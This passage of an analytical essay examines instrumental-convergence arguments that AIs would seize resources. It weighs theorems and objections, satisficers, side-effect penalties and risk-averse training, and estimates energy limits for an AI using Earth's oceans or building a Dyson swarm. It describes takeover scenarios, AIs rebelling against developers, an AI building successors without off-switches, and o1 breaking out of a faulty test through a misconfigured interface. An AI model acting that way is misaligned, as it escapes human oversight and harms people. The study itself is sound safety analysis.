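Matter and energy do not appear in any of these proofs. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others, and their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

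### Are more options the same thing as more resources?

Gallow thinks they are not. Like Thorstad with the bank robbery, Gallow holds that an agent need not pursue everything it would find useful, but Gallow's reason is that the pursuit can have drawbacks. Most people sensibly do not try to become billionaires, because trying takes years and usually fails. One might reply that a superintelligence could get rich easily. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so a claim about the drawbacks it faces is already a claim about its desires.

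The central result is that random desires are as likely to favour any act A over any act B as the reverse. To see why, we can subtract the common expected value from every world's degree of satisfaction, which makes each degree symmetric around zero. The difference between the expected utilities of A and B is then a weighted sum of these independent degrees, so it is also symmetric around zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

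With three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to be the best choice, and Gallow finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that acts A and B each lead for certain to a different world, while C leads to one of two further worlds on the toss of a coin, and that the values of all four worlds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If C has expected utility c, both A and B fall below it with probability c². The average of c² is 7/24, so C is best about 29 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent each for A and B. An average of two draws is less often extreme than a single draw, so C is less likely to be the best act and also less likely to be the worst.

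A machine with random desires is similarly biased towards keeping them. Suppose it can either change its desires, after which it would certainly choose prize a, or keep them and choose freely between a and b. As in the earlier fork, one option leads to one possible world and the other to two: changing leads only to a world where it chooses a, while keeping leads to a world where it chooses a or one where it chooses b. If all three worlds' values come from the same distribution, the machine keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

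The remaining bias Gallow identifies is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one example, a machine sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If each of 26 prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first only if that is the favourite, so it waits with probability 25/26. But this bias can also favour risking death. Gallow imagines a machine that can either stay safely alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette, so a random agent that commits to a plan at the start will probably play. This result depends on the safe option ending the game. A machine that stays alive normally has further decisions to make, and if the model included them, the machine might well be more likely to choose the safe option.

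Gallow concludes that we should not think a random agent is more likely than not to make choices that help it acquire resources. Better technology may have unpredictable results, which counts against pursuing it. A world without people might also involve fewer decisions, because agents tend to force decisions on one another.

The even-odds result is weaker than it looks because it compares one complete plan with another. At the original fork, outcome 1 has even odds against outcome 2 and against outcome 3, yet the machine still goes right two times out of three. Similarly, any two plans could be evenly matched while most of the best plans began by gathering energy. Whether most of them would begin that way depends on the decision, and Gallow does not claim to know which decisions a superintelligence would face.

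Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow proves that in a decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. If one of four acts is to seize everything, it has at least a 12.5 percent chance of being chosen.

### When can we compare two positions by their power?

Tarsney uses decision trees in which the agent chooses some branches, chance settles others, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan for the tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. One position has more power than another, in the sense of inclusion, if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power, because the larger set of lotteries is never worse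 and is better for some goals.

His stronger relation, interiority, requires the larger set to extend the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can set the probability of each anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4. With more energy, it could set them anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The extra energy lets it make its favorite outcome more likely, whichever that is, so a random agent chooses the energy with probability 1. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility rises from 0.55 to 0.7. It would accept up to about a 21 percent risk of the worst outcome to get the extra energy.

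Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. An ability that requires no sacrifice is never a disadvantage, but the same is true of a free supply of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, also show that agents may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. The results cover survival too, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. He calls the link to resources "more tenuous" because the assumption that money or energy helps with every possible end is somewhat idealised.

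Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither relation applies to them. Tarsney therefore also allows relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but then agents are not always more likely to choose the larger set of options. Suppose that outcome 3 has a probability of 1/6 whatever happens. Going left gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 and outcome 2 a probability of 1/3. Going right lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3 for outcome 1 and 1/2 for outcome 2, or 1/6 for outcome 1 and 2/3 for outcome 2. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes left, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes right, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way. The extra option on the right is useful only to agents that would have gone right without it. If the relabelled lotteries from the smaller set lie strictly inside the larger set, a random agent is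 again more likely than not to choose the larger set.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do. Consider an example with four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

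| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A symmetric distribution can consist almost entirely of either kind of goal, so we cannot tell which position a random agent would choose just from knowing that the distribution favours no outcome.

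The difficulty shrinks when an agent can gain absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome for certain can get its favourite, so no position is better for any goal. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is nearly as good. Tarsney expects the prospect of such power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the drawbacks are very large. In a world of many comparable powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, he thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative. The argument that Earth would be lost rests on the assumption that nobody can stop the machine, which is the situation where his results are most informative.

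One agent's having power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each could have any topping by suggesting it. All of them have absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not defer, an agent has the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it.

### How much of this bears on catastrophe?

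Thorstad distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together.

- Goal Realization: some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

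The argument about Earth depends on something like the last claim. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that only their conjecture connects this to taking resources. An agent with more POWER is better placed to reach its goals, but those goals might be to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad describes the theorems' scope fairly, and Turner and colleagues themselves call the link to taking resources a conjecture.

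Thorstad's most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely among harmless activities such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. With two states outside and 98 inside, an agent equally likely to favour any of them would enter 98 percent of the time. Thorstad says defenders of the theorem can accept this result, which would give developers an easy way to make AIs harmless. Otherwise, they can say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but then they can no longer count states to show that it would avoid shutdown.

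The second answer is better. An agent that wants paperclips stays out of Dreamland because it gives every state there the same low score, however many there are. But this answer gives up symmetry, because it relies on knowing which states a goal is likely to score alike. Arbital's short programs partly account for this, since a program that counts paperclips ignores the sheep. Dreamland, like the four tunes, is therefore a good objection to counting states without regard to what they contain, but it doesn't show how to make a machine harmless if its goals concern the outside world.

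Thorstad also calls permutations "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if they were shuffled tells us little about its behaviour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four acts make a crime the best choice, but he is no more likely to commit one than before.

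Arbital makes the same point about the individual case. If you treasure a particular oak tree, it is irrelevant that most other utility functions you might have had would favour cutting it down. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, noting that the permutations are not equally likely because designers try to specify good rewards. But they suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify. Their count is meant for someone who has no information about the goal, and it becomes a less reliable guide as that person learns more. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against predictions about how a particular AI will behave. It does not count against the conditional claim about goals that really are random, and Tarsney does not say that the goals of real AIs will be random.

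In his earlier paper, Thorstad also raises what he calls the wise fool problem. The theorems are about agents clever enough to overpower humanity, yet they model these agents with simple reinforcement learning, which leaves little room for responding to moral reasons. The orthogonality thesis partly answers this, because an agent can understand a moral reason without caring about it. Thorstad grants that a superintelligence might lack the motivation to act on moral reasons, but he wants an argument that it would lack it. For an agent with random goals, the argument is that a draw that favours no outcome does not favour the morally better ones.

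### From options to matter and energy

Suppose a machine has enough energy to do any one of ten jobs, and could spend an hour collecting enough to do any one of twenty, including the original ten. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the twenty, and it cares only about which job gets done. It collects the energy with probability 3/4, because half the time its favourite is one of the new jobs, and the rest of the time it is indifferent and chooses at random. If it also slightly prefers to finish sooner, the probability falls to about 1/2, because it starts work at once whenever its favourite is one of the original ten. With that same slight preference and 90 new jobs instead of ten, the probability would be about 9/10.

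A random agent is therefore likely to gather resources when doing so makes many new outcomes possible and requires giving up little. Whether matter and energy meet this condition depends on physics and technology, which none of these theorems cover.

How much an agent would risk to gain resources depends on how its goals are drawn, even when the draw favours no outcome in advance. Suppose an agent can bring about any of 9 outcomes with the energy it has, and seizing its neighbours' supply would add another 90. If the attempt fails, the neighbours switch it off for good, which is the hundredth outcome. If exactly one outcome is worth anything to the agent, and each is equally likely to be the one, then in 90 draws out of 100 it can get what it wants only by seizing the supply, and it will try however small its chance of success. If instead every outcome is worth 1 except a randomly chosen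 one worth 0, the agent can already get an outcome worth 1, so it has nothing to gain by trying.

Resources matter more directly when goals are short programs. If a goal is to maximize a count of something, more material usually raises the score, even if it makes no new kind of outcome possible. According to Arbital, most programs in its draw would probably have a use for more energy, since few would combine a limited task with a penalty for side effects. This seems plausible for goals like making paperclips or diamonds, but it is much less clear what a typical program of nearly 1,000 bits would reward.

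An agent with near-absolute power picks its favourite outcome, so the chance that people do well depends on how many of the possible outcomes are good for them. If people thrive in one of 1,000 outcomes, an agent with random goals chooses that outcome with probability 1/1,000. If we divide that outcome into 1,000 versions and leave the others whole, the probability rises to about 1/2. Dividing only the good outcome seems arbitrary, since the others could be divided too. Most ways of arranging Earth's atoms contain no living people, which favours the lower figure, but only if the agent's goals distinguish among those arrangements about as finely as among arrangements with people.

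## Which goals would stop at a limited amount?

Any large enough collection of random goals includes some that need very little matter or energy. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources, improve its own mind or invent new technology first, because doing so would delay the milk.

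The need to hurry limits the machine here. If the goal were to bring the milk at any time, a detour to gather resources would no longer make the outcome worse, and it might make delivery a little more certain. Even when it has to hurry, the machine still has a reason to act after delivering the milk, because it can't be quite sure that it brought the right carton, and a late correction is better than none.

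A fixed deadline removes that reason to continue. If only milk delivered in the next ten minutes counts, nothing the machine does afterwards can change its score. All its options then score the same, so it has no reason to switch itself off either, and its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

### Making sure of the count

A satiable goal is one that limited resources can fulfil, so that more of them add little or nothing. A goal with a fixed target, such as making exactly one million paperclips, may not be satiable. Bostrom illustrates this with an even smaller target of 32 paperclips. After making them, an agent that maximises expected utility could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing by checking, any gain is enough reason to continue. The button-presser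 from Arbital's list can likewise always add another wall to its fortress.

*Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, makes the stronger claim that an agent that wants ten paperclips always gains more by becoming surer that it has ten than by stopping. This is true only if the agent loses nothing by making the extra effort, as an example shows.

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. When the machine first finishes its task, the chance that it has failed is 8 percent, and each further unit of energy it uses halves that chance. The first unit adds 0.04 to expected utility, the second 0.02, and the nth 0.08/2ⁿ. If the machine gives up nothing by using energy, it never stops using more. Now suppose each unit it uses also lowers its utility by a small amount c, perhaps because it has another use for the energy. It uses the nth unit only if 0.08/2ⁿ is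 greater than c. With c = 0.001, it uses the sixth unit, which adds 0.00125, but not the seventh, which would add 0.000625.

The table also covers a case in which extra effort loses its usefulness more slowly, with the chance of failure after n units equal to 8 percent divided by n + 1.

| Cost of each unit | Units bought if each one halves the chance of failure | Units bought if the chance is 8 percent ÷ (n + 1) |
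|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6 | 8 |
| One millionth | 16 | 282 |
| One billionth | 26 | 8,943 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

A tiny downside is therefore enough to stop the machine quickly in the halving case. It is much less effective in the other case, and we don't know which case better describes a machine guarding a button against every possible threat for billions of years.

For the agent to stop at a limited amount, every unit of resources it gathers also has to reduce its utility. Bostrom expects mature technology to include von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. The agent would lose utility only for building and launching one successful probe, and the copies could then gather resources across much of the observable universe. If that loss is 0.001 and the launch would eventually remove nearly all of the 8 percent chance of failure, the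 agent gains almost 0.08 in expected utility.

### Goals limited to a place or a period

An agent might care only about what happens on its home planet, or in a single room. Bostrom argues that it would still have reason to gather resources from everywhere else. It could use them to build computers that work out the best arrangement of the room, and defences to protect it. In the region model, an agent with a local goal is indifferent to every region but one. It can still look for materials in the other regions, including in the surroundings of any people who live there.

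A time limit works better, because resources that arrive after the deadline are useless. But a deadline that rules out distant stars can still leave plenty of time to use the nearest power station.

Discounting, which gives less weight to results the later they come, need not stop an agent from expanding. Resources obtained in the very distant future are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but Bostrom points out that the resources spent to obtain them are discounted too. Suppose a probe uses one unit of resources and brings back three units ten years later. An agent that halves the value of anything ten years away counts the return as 1.5 units, so it sends the probe. The same probe would also be worth sending in 100 million years, because the extra delay shrinks the value of what it uses and what it brings back by the same factor.

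A steeper discount does change the decision. If the agent keeps only 30 percent of a thing's value per decade, the three units count as 0.9, and it never sends a probe. The decision depends on how long the agent waits between spending resources and getting a return. This is not very reassuring for people on Earth, because Earth's resources would be among the quickest to collect for an impatient agent that started here. In Thompson's model, impatience also led the AI to plunder people when it could have taxed them.

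### Penalties for side effects

Designers could also lower the agent's utility for every change it makes to the world beyond its task. According to Arbital, an agent with such a penalty might take only the minimum it needs, provided its goals are also ones it can satisfy within a limited region and time and with limited effort.

The limited task and the penalty are both needed. Without the penalty, a machine with a limited task would go back to checking its work endlessly. A paperclip maximiser has no limited task, so it would accept the penalty for as long as the extra paperclips were worth more. When the two are combined, the penalty acts like c in the table, and the machine stops once another check would raise the penalty more than its chance of success.

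The difficulty is measuring side effects. An agent that maximises utility looks for whatever plan scores best, including plans that its designers forgot to penalise. Arbital calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem and gives the example of an AI whose utility function rewards it for having an off-switch. The AI keeps its own switch but builds successors that have none. Similarly, a machine penalised for using energy might build a second machine to use the energy instead.

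### Agents that accept "good enough"

Another approach limits how the agent chooses instead of limiting its goal. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level, even if a better one exists. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine expected paperclips. It meets this target once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no need to make more or to recount the ones it has.

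Armstrong worries that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser to reach its target. A maximiser with the same utility function would produce at least as much expected utility, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and it can easily rewrite its code, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest option. Yudkowsky makes the same point in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he compares the satisficer to a lazy person who can create hard-working genies. Creating them might take the least effort. He concludes that satisficing is not reflectively stable, meaning that an agent able to examine and change itself might not remain a satisficer.

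One of Armstrong's readers offered a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, which meets her target, so she turns herself into one. Another reader replied that a satisficer that chose a whole plan in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself. That is true, but Sally's plan would then be the same as a maximiser's.

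The general argument is weaker than the example. It shows that becoming a maximiser is one acceptable option for a satisficer, but a harmless plan that reaches the target is equally acceptable. The choice between them depends on a tie-breaking rule, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't include. If the rule favours the easiest option, the satisficer might well build a maximiser. Favouring the smallest effect on the world would prevent this, but the designers would then have to measure side effects after all.

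Some of Armstrong's readers preferred to put the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility. Suppose a gamble has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer is content with the gamble, while an agent that ignores everything after the ninth paperclip would rather make nine. But this agent is still a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it will keep counting its nine paperclips if counting has no downside.

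Another suggestion was an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. It would avoid creating a paperclip maximiser, because that would make far too many. Armstrong answered that such agents are already maximisers, and that the disagreement was only about words. I think the suggestion has some substance, because this agent loses its score if it expects too many paperclips, while the others just gain nothing from the extra ones.

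### One open-ended goal among many

A trained AI may well have many goals at once. Yudkowsky imagines that training produces a utility function with a hundred uncontrolled parts. He expects that at least one would probably depend on enough of the world that the agent could always do slightly better by using more energy. Satisfying the other 99 wouldn't stop the agent from seeking more, because all plans that fully satisfy them score the same on those parts, and the agent would choose among these plans by the open-ended part.

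The chance that at least one of the hundred parts is open-ended depends on how common open-ended parts are. If each part independently has a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one is 99.4 percent. At 1 percent each, it is 63 percent, and at 0.1 percent, it is less than 10 percent. But the parts are probably not independent, because the same training shapes all of them and might limit all of them or none.

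The argument also assumes that the satisfied parts stay satisfied whatever the agent does next. Suppose one part is for a particular forest to remain standing. This part is easy to satisfy, but burning the forest for energy would violate it, and that loss may outweigh what the open-ended part would gain. One unlimited goal is enough to make an agent want more resources, but its other goals can still restrict where it gets them.

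Yudkowsky thinks a utility function covering the agent's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort, which is a reason to expect open-ended parts to be common. It also supports Arbital's view that most short programs in its draw would lack a limited task and a side-effect penalty.

### Are such agents rare, or hard to build?

A goal that rarely turns up in a random draw may still be easy to build on purpose. Hardly any randomly generated programs sort a list of names, but a programming student can write one that does. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act over the other. Goals that favour restraint therefore exist, although Gallow notes that the proof doesn't show how likely they are.

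According to Arbital, developers would have to build restrained agents deliberately, and if an attempt failed, the agent would default to taking more. Arbital makes no claim about how often developers would try or succeed.

Yudkowsky argues that commercial pressure works against AIs that would settle for a limited amount. If OpenAI built an AI that ran away to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Customers want AIs that can cure cancer, and an AI that gives up easily won't do that. Companies therefore train AIs on harder and harder problems, which selects for systems that try harder. If one company stopped, Meta or a start-up would carry on.

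Yudkowsky's example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason by reinforcing the chains of thought that led to correct answers. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text called a flag, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the flag. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn without having feelings about pawns. A version that let you take a pawn when it was sure of winning would be no simpler to build.

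This is good evidence that training for difficult tasks produces persistence, but a system can persist in a task without endlessly seeking resources. Stockfish stops when the game is over, and o1 had what it needed once it had the flag. Customers also pay for the computing power that an AI uses, so they have reason to prefer one that solves the problem cheaply and stops. Commercial pressure therefore seems likely to produce machines that don't give up, but it is less clear that it would produce machines that always seek more resources.

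Yudkowsky could reply that the difference matters little for the largest tasks. An AI told to cure ageing can use enormous resources before it finishes, and nobody can say in advance how much would be enough.

### Wanting more without gambling for it

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, accept that it may be extremely difficult to train an AI not to care about acquiring resources. They propose training it to dislike risk, with a utility function such as

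u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars. Utility rises with every dollar but never reaches 1. It is about 0.63 at $100 and 0.99995 at $1,000, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to this AI than $1,000.

Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. It thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promise of $394 would then be enough to make it cooperate, because 0.51 × u(394) is slightly more than 0.5. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would have to be promised about 98 percent of the universe.

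This agent avoids Armstrong's problem because it is already a maximiser, so it gains nothing by becoming one. Thornley and MacAskill add that it can't be led into trading in circles, and that it rejects a long series of independent gambles if it would reject each one alone. They therefore expect the agent to keep its preferences after examining them, however strange those preferences seem to us.

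But the agent still prefers more to less, so it would take everything if it could do so safely and had no other reason to refrain. If it is 99 percent sure that a rebellion would succeed and 98 percent sure of being paid, no payment is large enough to keep it from rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill say their scheme would not work on AIs that are nearly certain of winning. They intend it for earlier, weaker AIs, which humans could pay to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe.

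Alex Mallen makes a related proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, March 2026). The main case is an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants a high score, which leads it to do sloppy safety research that looks good. If developers satisfied that second wish, the AI might concentrate on the research. This proposal is also mainly for AIs that can't yet overpower their developers, and Mallen would rather avoid creating the unintended wish at all.

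Attempts to train models to be risk-averse have had mixed results. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. Two Gemma models, from Google, behaved almost the same without the description as with it. Two Qwen models, from Alibaba, improved much less on the same test, although the best versions held up well when the researchers changed the format of the questions. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted.

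The training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, but it hardly changed their answers to questions about seeking wealth. We would expect this if disliking risk and wanting less are separate traits. The stakes in these tests were imaginary, and Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody can safely test whether the caution would last if an AI had a real chance to take over.

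Without such training, many newer models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which the researchers count as perfectly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not inevitably make them risk-neutral.

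## Why Earth's oceans and sunlight, when the solar system is so large?

An AI that can always use more energy may find better places than Earth to get it. Tipler (2015) points out in *AI's Will Save Us All* that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have a whole universe to expand into. He expects them to leave Earth "and never look back", as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley.

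Much of the physics supports Tipler. Sunlight is more than six times as strong at Mercury's distance from the Sun as at Earth's, and a solar collector in orbit has no nights or clouds. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape Mercury's gravity and about 63 million to escape Earth's. The comparison with the Rift Valley supports Tipler less, because millions of people still live there and farm the land. He also suggests that AIs might take other planets apart, but gives no physical reason why they would spare Earth.

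Earth's share of the Sun's light is easy to work out. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance d its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The share is therefore

R²/4d² = (6,370 km)² / (4 × (150 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* gives the same ratio but converts it to 0.0000045 percent, which is a hundred times too high. The correct figure is 0.000000045 percent.

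The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (joules per second), of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ reach Earth. The table compares some amounts of energy with these two rates.

| | Energy (joules) | Time the Sun takes to emit it | Time Earth takes to receive it as sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in one year | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 millionths of a second | 1 hour |
| Heating and boiling away the oceans | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 9 seconds | 650 years |
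| Taking Mercury apart | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 80 minutes | 330,000 years |
| Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 11 hours | 2.9 million years |
| Taking Earth apart | 2.5 × 10³² | 1 week | 45 million years |

The oceans are an enormous resource for a machine limited to the energy available on Earth, but they would provide less energy than a machine capturing the Sun's whole output collects in a day. The argument that an AI would use the oceans therefore applies mostly to its early stages.

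### The oceans as coolant and fuel

If Anyone Builds It replies to Tipler's kind of objection by first pointing out that the AI would start out on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which it has to get rid of to keep working. Water is very good for this, because warming a kilogram to boiling point and turning it into steam absorbs about 2.6 million joules. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore cool itself by boiling away about 400 kilograms a second.

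Cooling is harder in space. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, note that a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a data centre in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each face, so shedding a gigawatt would take more than a square kilometre of panel, even if no sunlight fell on it. An AI trying to act quickly might well prefer to cool its hardware with seawater.

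The oceans could absorb a large but limited amount of heat. They contain about 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, according to *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (2017). *Risks for Life on Proxima b from Sterilizing Impacts* (Siraj and Loeb, 2020) estimates how big an asteroid would have to be to boil them off, using about 3 × 10²⁷ joules to vaporise the water and 3 × 10²⁶ to heat it first. The heating figure is a little low, because most seawater is only a few degrees above freezing and would need about 5 × 10²⁶ joules. The corrected figure gives the total of 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules in the table.

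Steam also stays on the planet, and it gives its heat back when it condenses. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, so the AI can use up the oceans' capacity to absorb heat only once. If computers on Earth produced as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, and none of it escaped, the oceans could absorb it for about 900 years. If the computers used one percent of the Sun's output, the oceans could absorb the heat for 16 minutes.

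Seawater also contains a fuel, deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that releases energy when its nuclei fuse. Each cubic metre of seawater holds about 33 grams of it. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would yield 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. This is more than twenty million times their estimate for all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, and would last 25 billion years at the current rate of human energy use. Their figure assumes a kind of reactor that nobody has built, which would fuse the deuterium completely, including the helium-3 and tritium that form along the way.

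An AI could not use this fuel quickly without leaving Earth, because the energy would end up as heat here. The fuel holds enough energy to boil the oceans more than 4,000 times. Long before it ran out, the AI would reach the limit on how fast the planet can lose heat.

### How much heat can Earth lose?

Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest. It stays at a steady temperature because it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. Burning fuel or fusing deuterium adds heat, so the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too. But Zhu and Zhu point out that solar and wind power on the ground mostly redirect energy that Earth would have absorbed anyway.

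The power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If machines add a fraction f of the heat that Earth already absorbs from the Sun, the new temperature is roughly

T = 288 × (1 + f)^¼ kelvin.

Nachtrieb and Smith put human energy use at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Earth absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year, around 6,000 times as much. After about thirteen doublings, human energy use would take up all of that sunlight, since 6,000 is less than 2¹³.

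| Doublings of today's energy use | Extra heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 percent | 0.01 °C | 15 °C |
| 6 | 1 percent | 0.8 °C | 16 °C |
| 10 | 17 percent | 11 °C | 26 °C |
| 12 | 68 percent | 40 °C | 55 °C |
| 13 | 135 percent | 69 °C | 84 °C |
| 14 | 271 percent | 112 °C | 127 °C |

These temperatures are rough and probably understate the warming, because a hotter ocean gives off more water vapour, which traps heat. But the oceans would warm slowly. Even after thirteen doublings, the machines would need about a century to bring all their water to 100 °C, and longer if any heat escaped. An AI that moved most of its industry into space within a few years might never boil the oceans, though it could still make the land far too hot for people.

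Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that Earth's surface would reach boiling point once energy use was about 22,000 times today's. Their figure fits a starting temperature of about −19 °C, Earth's temperature without its greenhouse effect. Starting from 15 °C, about 11,000 times is enough. The correction brings the limit forward by only one doubling, which illustrates their main point that when growth is exponential, even large errors in estimating the size of a resource make little difference to when it runs out.

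The date depends much more on the growth rate. At 15 percent a year, which Nachtrieb and Smith take from the recent growth of AI's electricity use, thirteen doublings take about 60 years. AI uses only a small part of the world's electricity, and they list several things that might slow this growth, including energy prices. But an economy run by machines could also grow faster. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI might speed up manufacturing, the number of robots last doubled in six years, but robots that build more robots might double their number in about one year with present technology. If energy use doubled as fast, it would reach the limit in about thirteen years.

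Heat also restricts machines much smaller than data centres. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, argued that heat would limit how fast microscopic robots could spread by consuming living things to copy themselves. He assumed they would use about 100 million joules for each kilogram they processed. At that rate, consuming 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, a low estimate for the whole biosphere, would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun in ten days. If the robots added only one percent to the heat Earth absorbs, they would still finish in less than three years. The heat might make them detectable, but it wouldn't slow them enough to offer much protection.

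An AI that wants to keep growing therefore has good reason to move into space, as Tipler expects. But its use of the Sun would still be a problem for people on Earth.

### How a Dyson swarm would darken Earth

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in 1960 proposed looking for such structures around other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest building one out of Mercury. Machines would mine the planet, turn the material into thin mirrors, and place them around the Sun at about Mercury's distance. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto engines that turn it into power.

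Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun with mirrors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg make these assumptions about the work:

- It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- The collectors deliver a third of the solar energy that falls on them.
- A tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material off the planet.
- It takes five years to turn that material into working collectors.
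- Half of the material is suitable.

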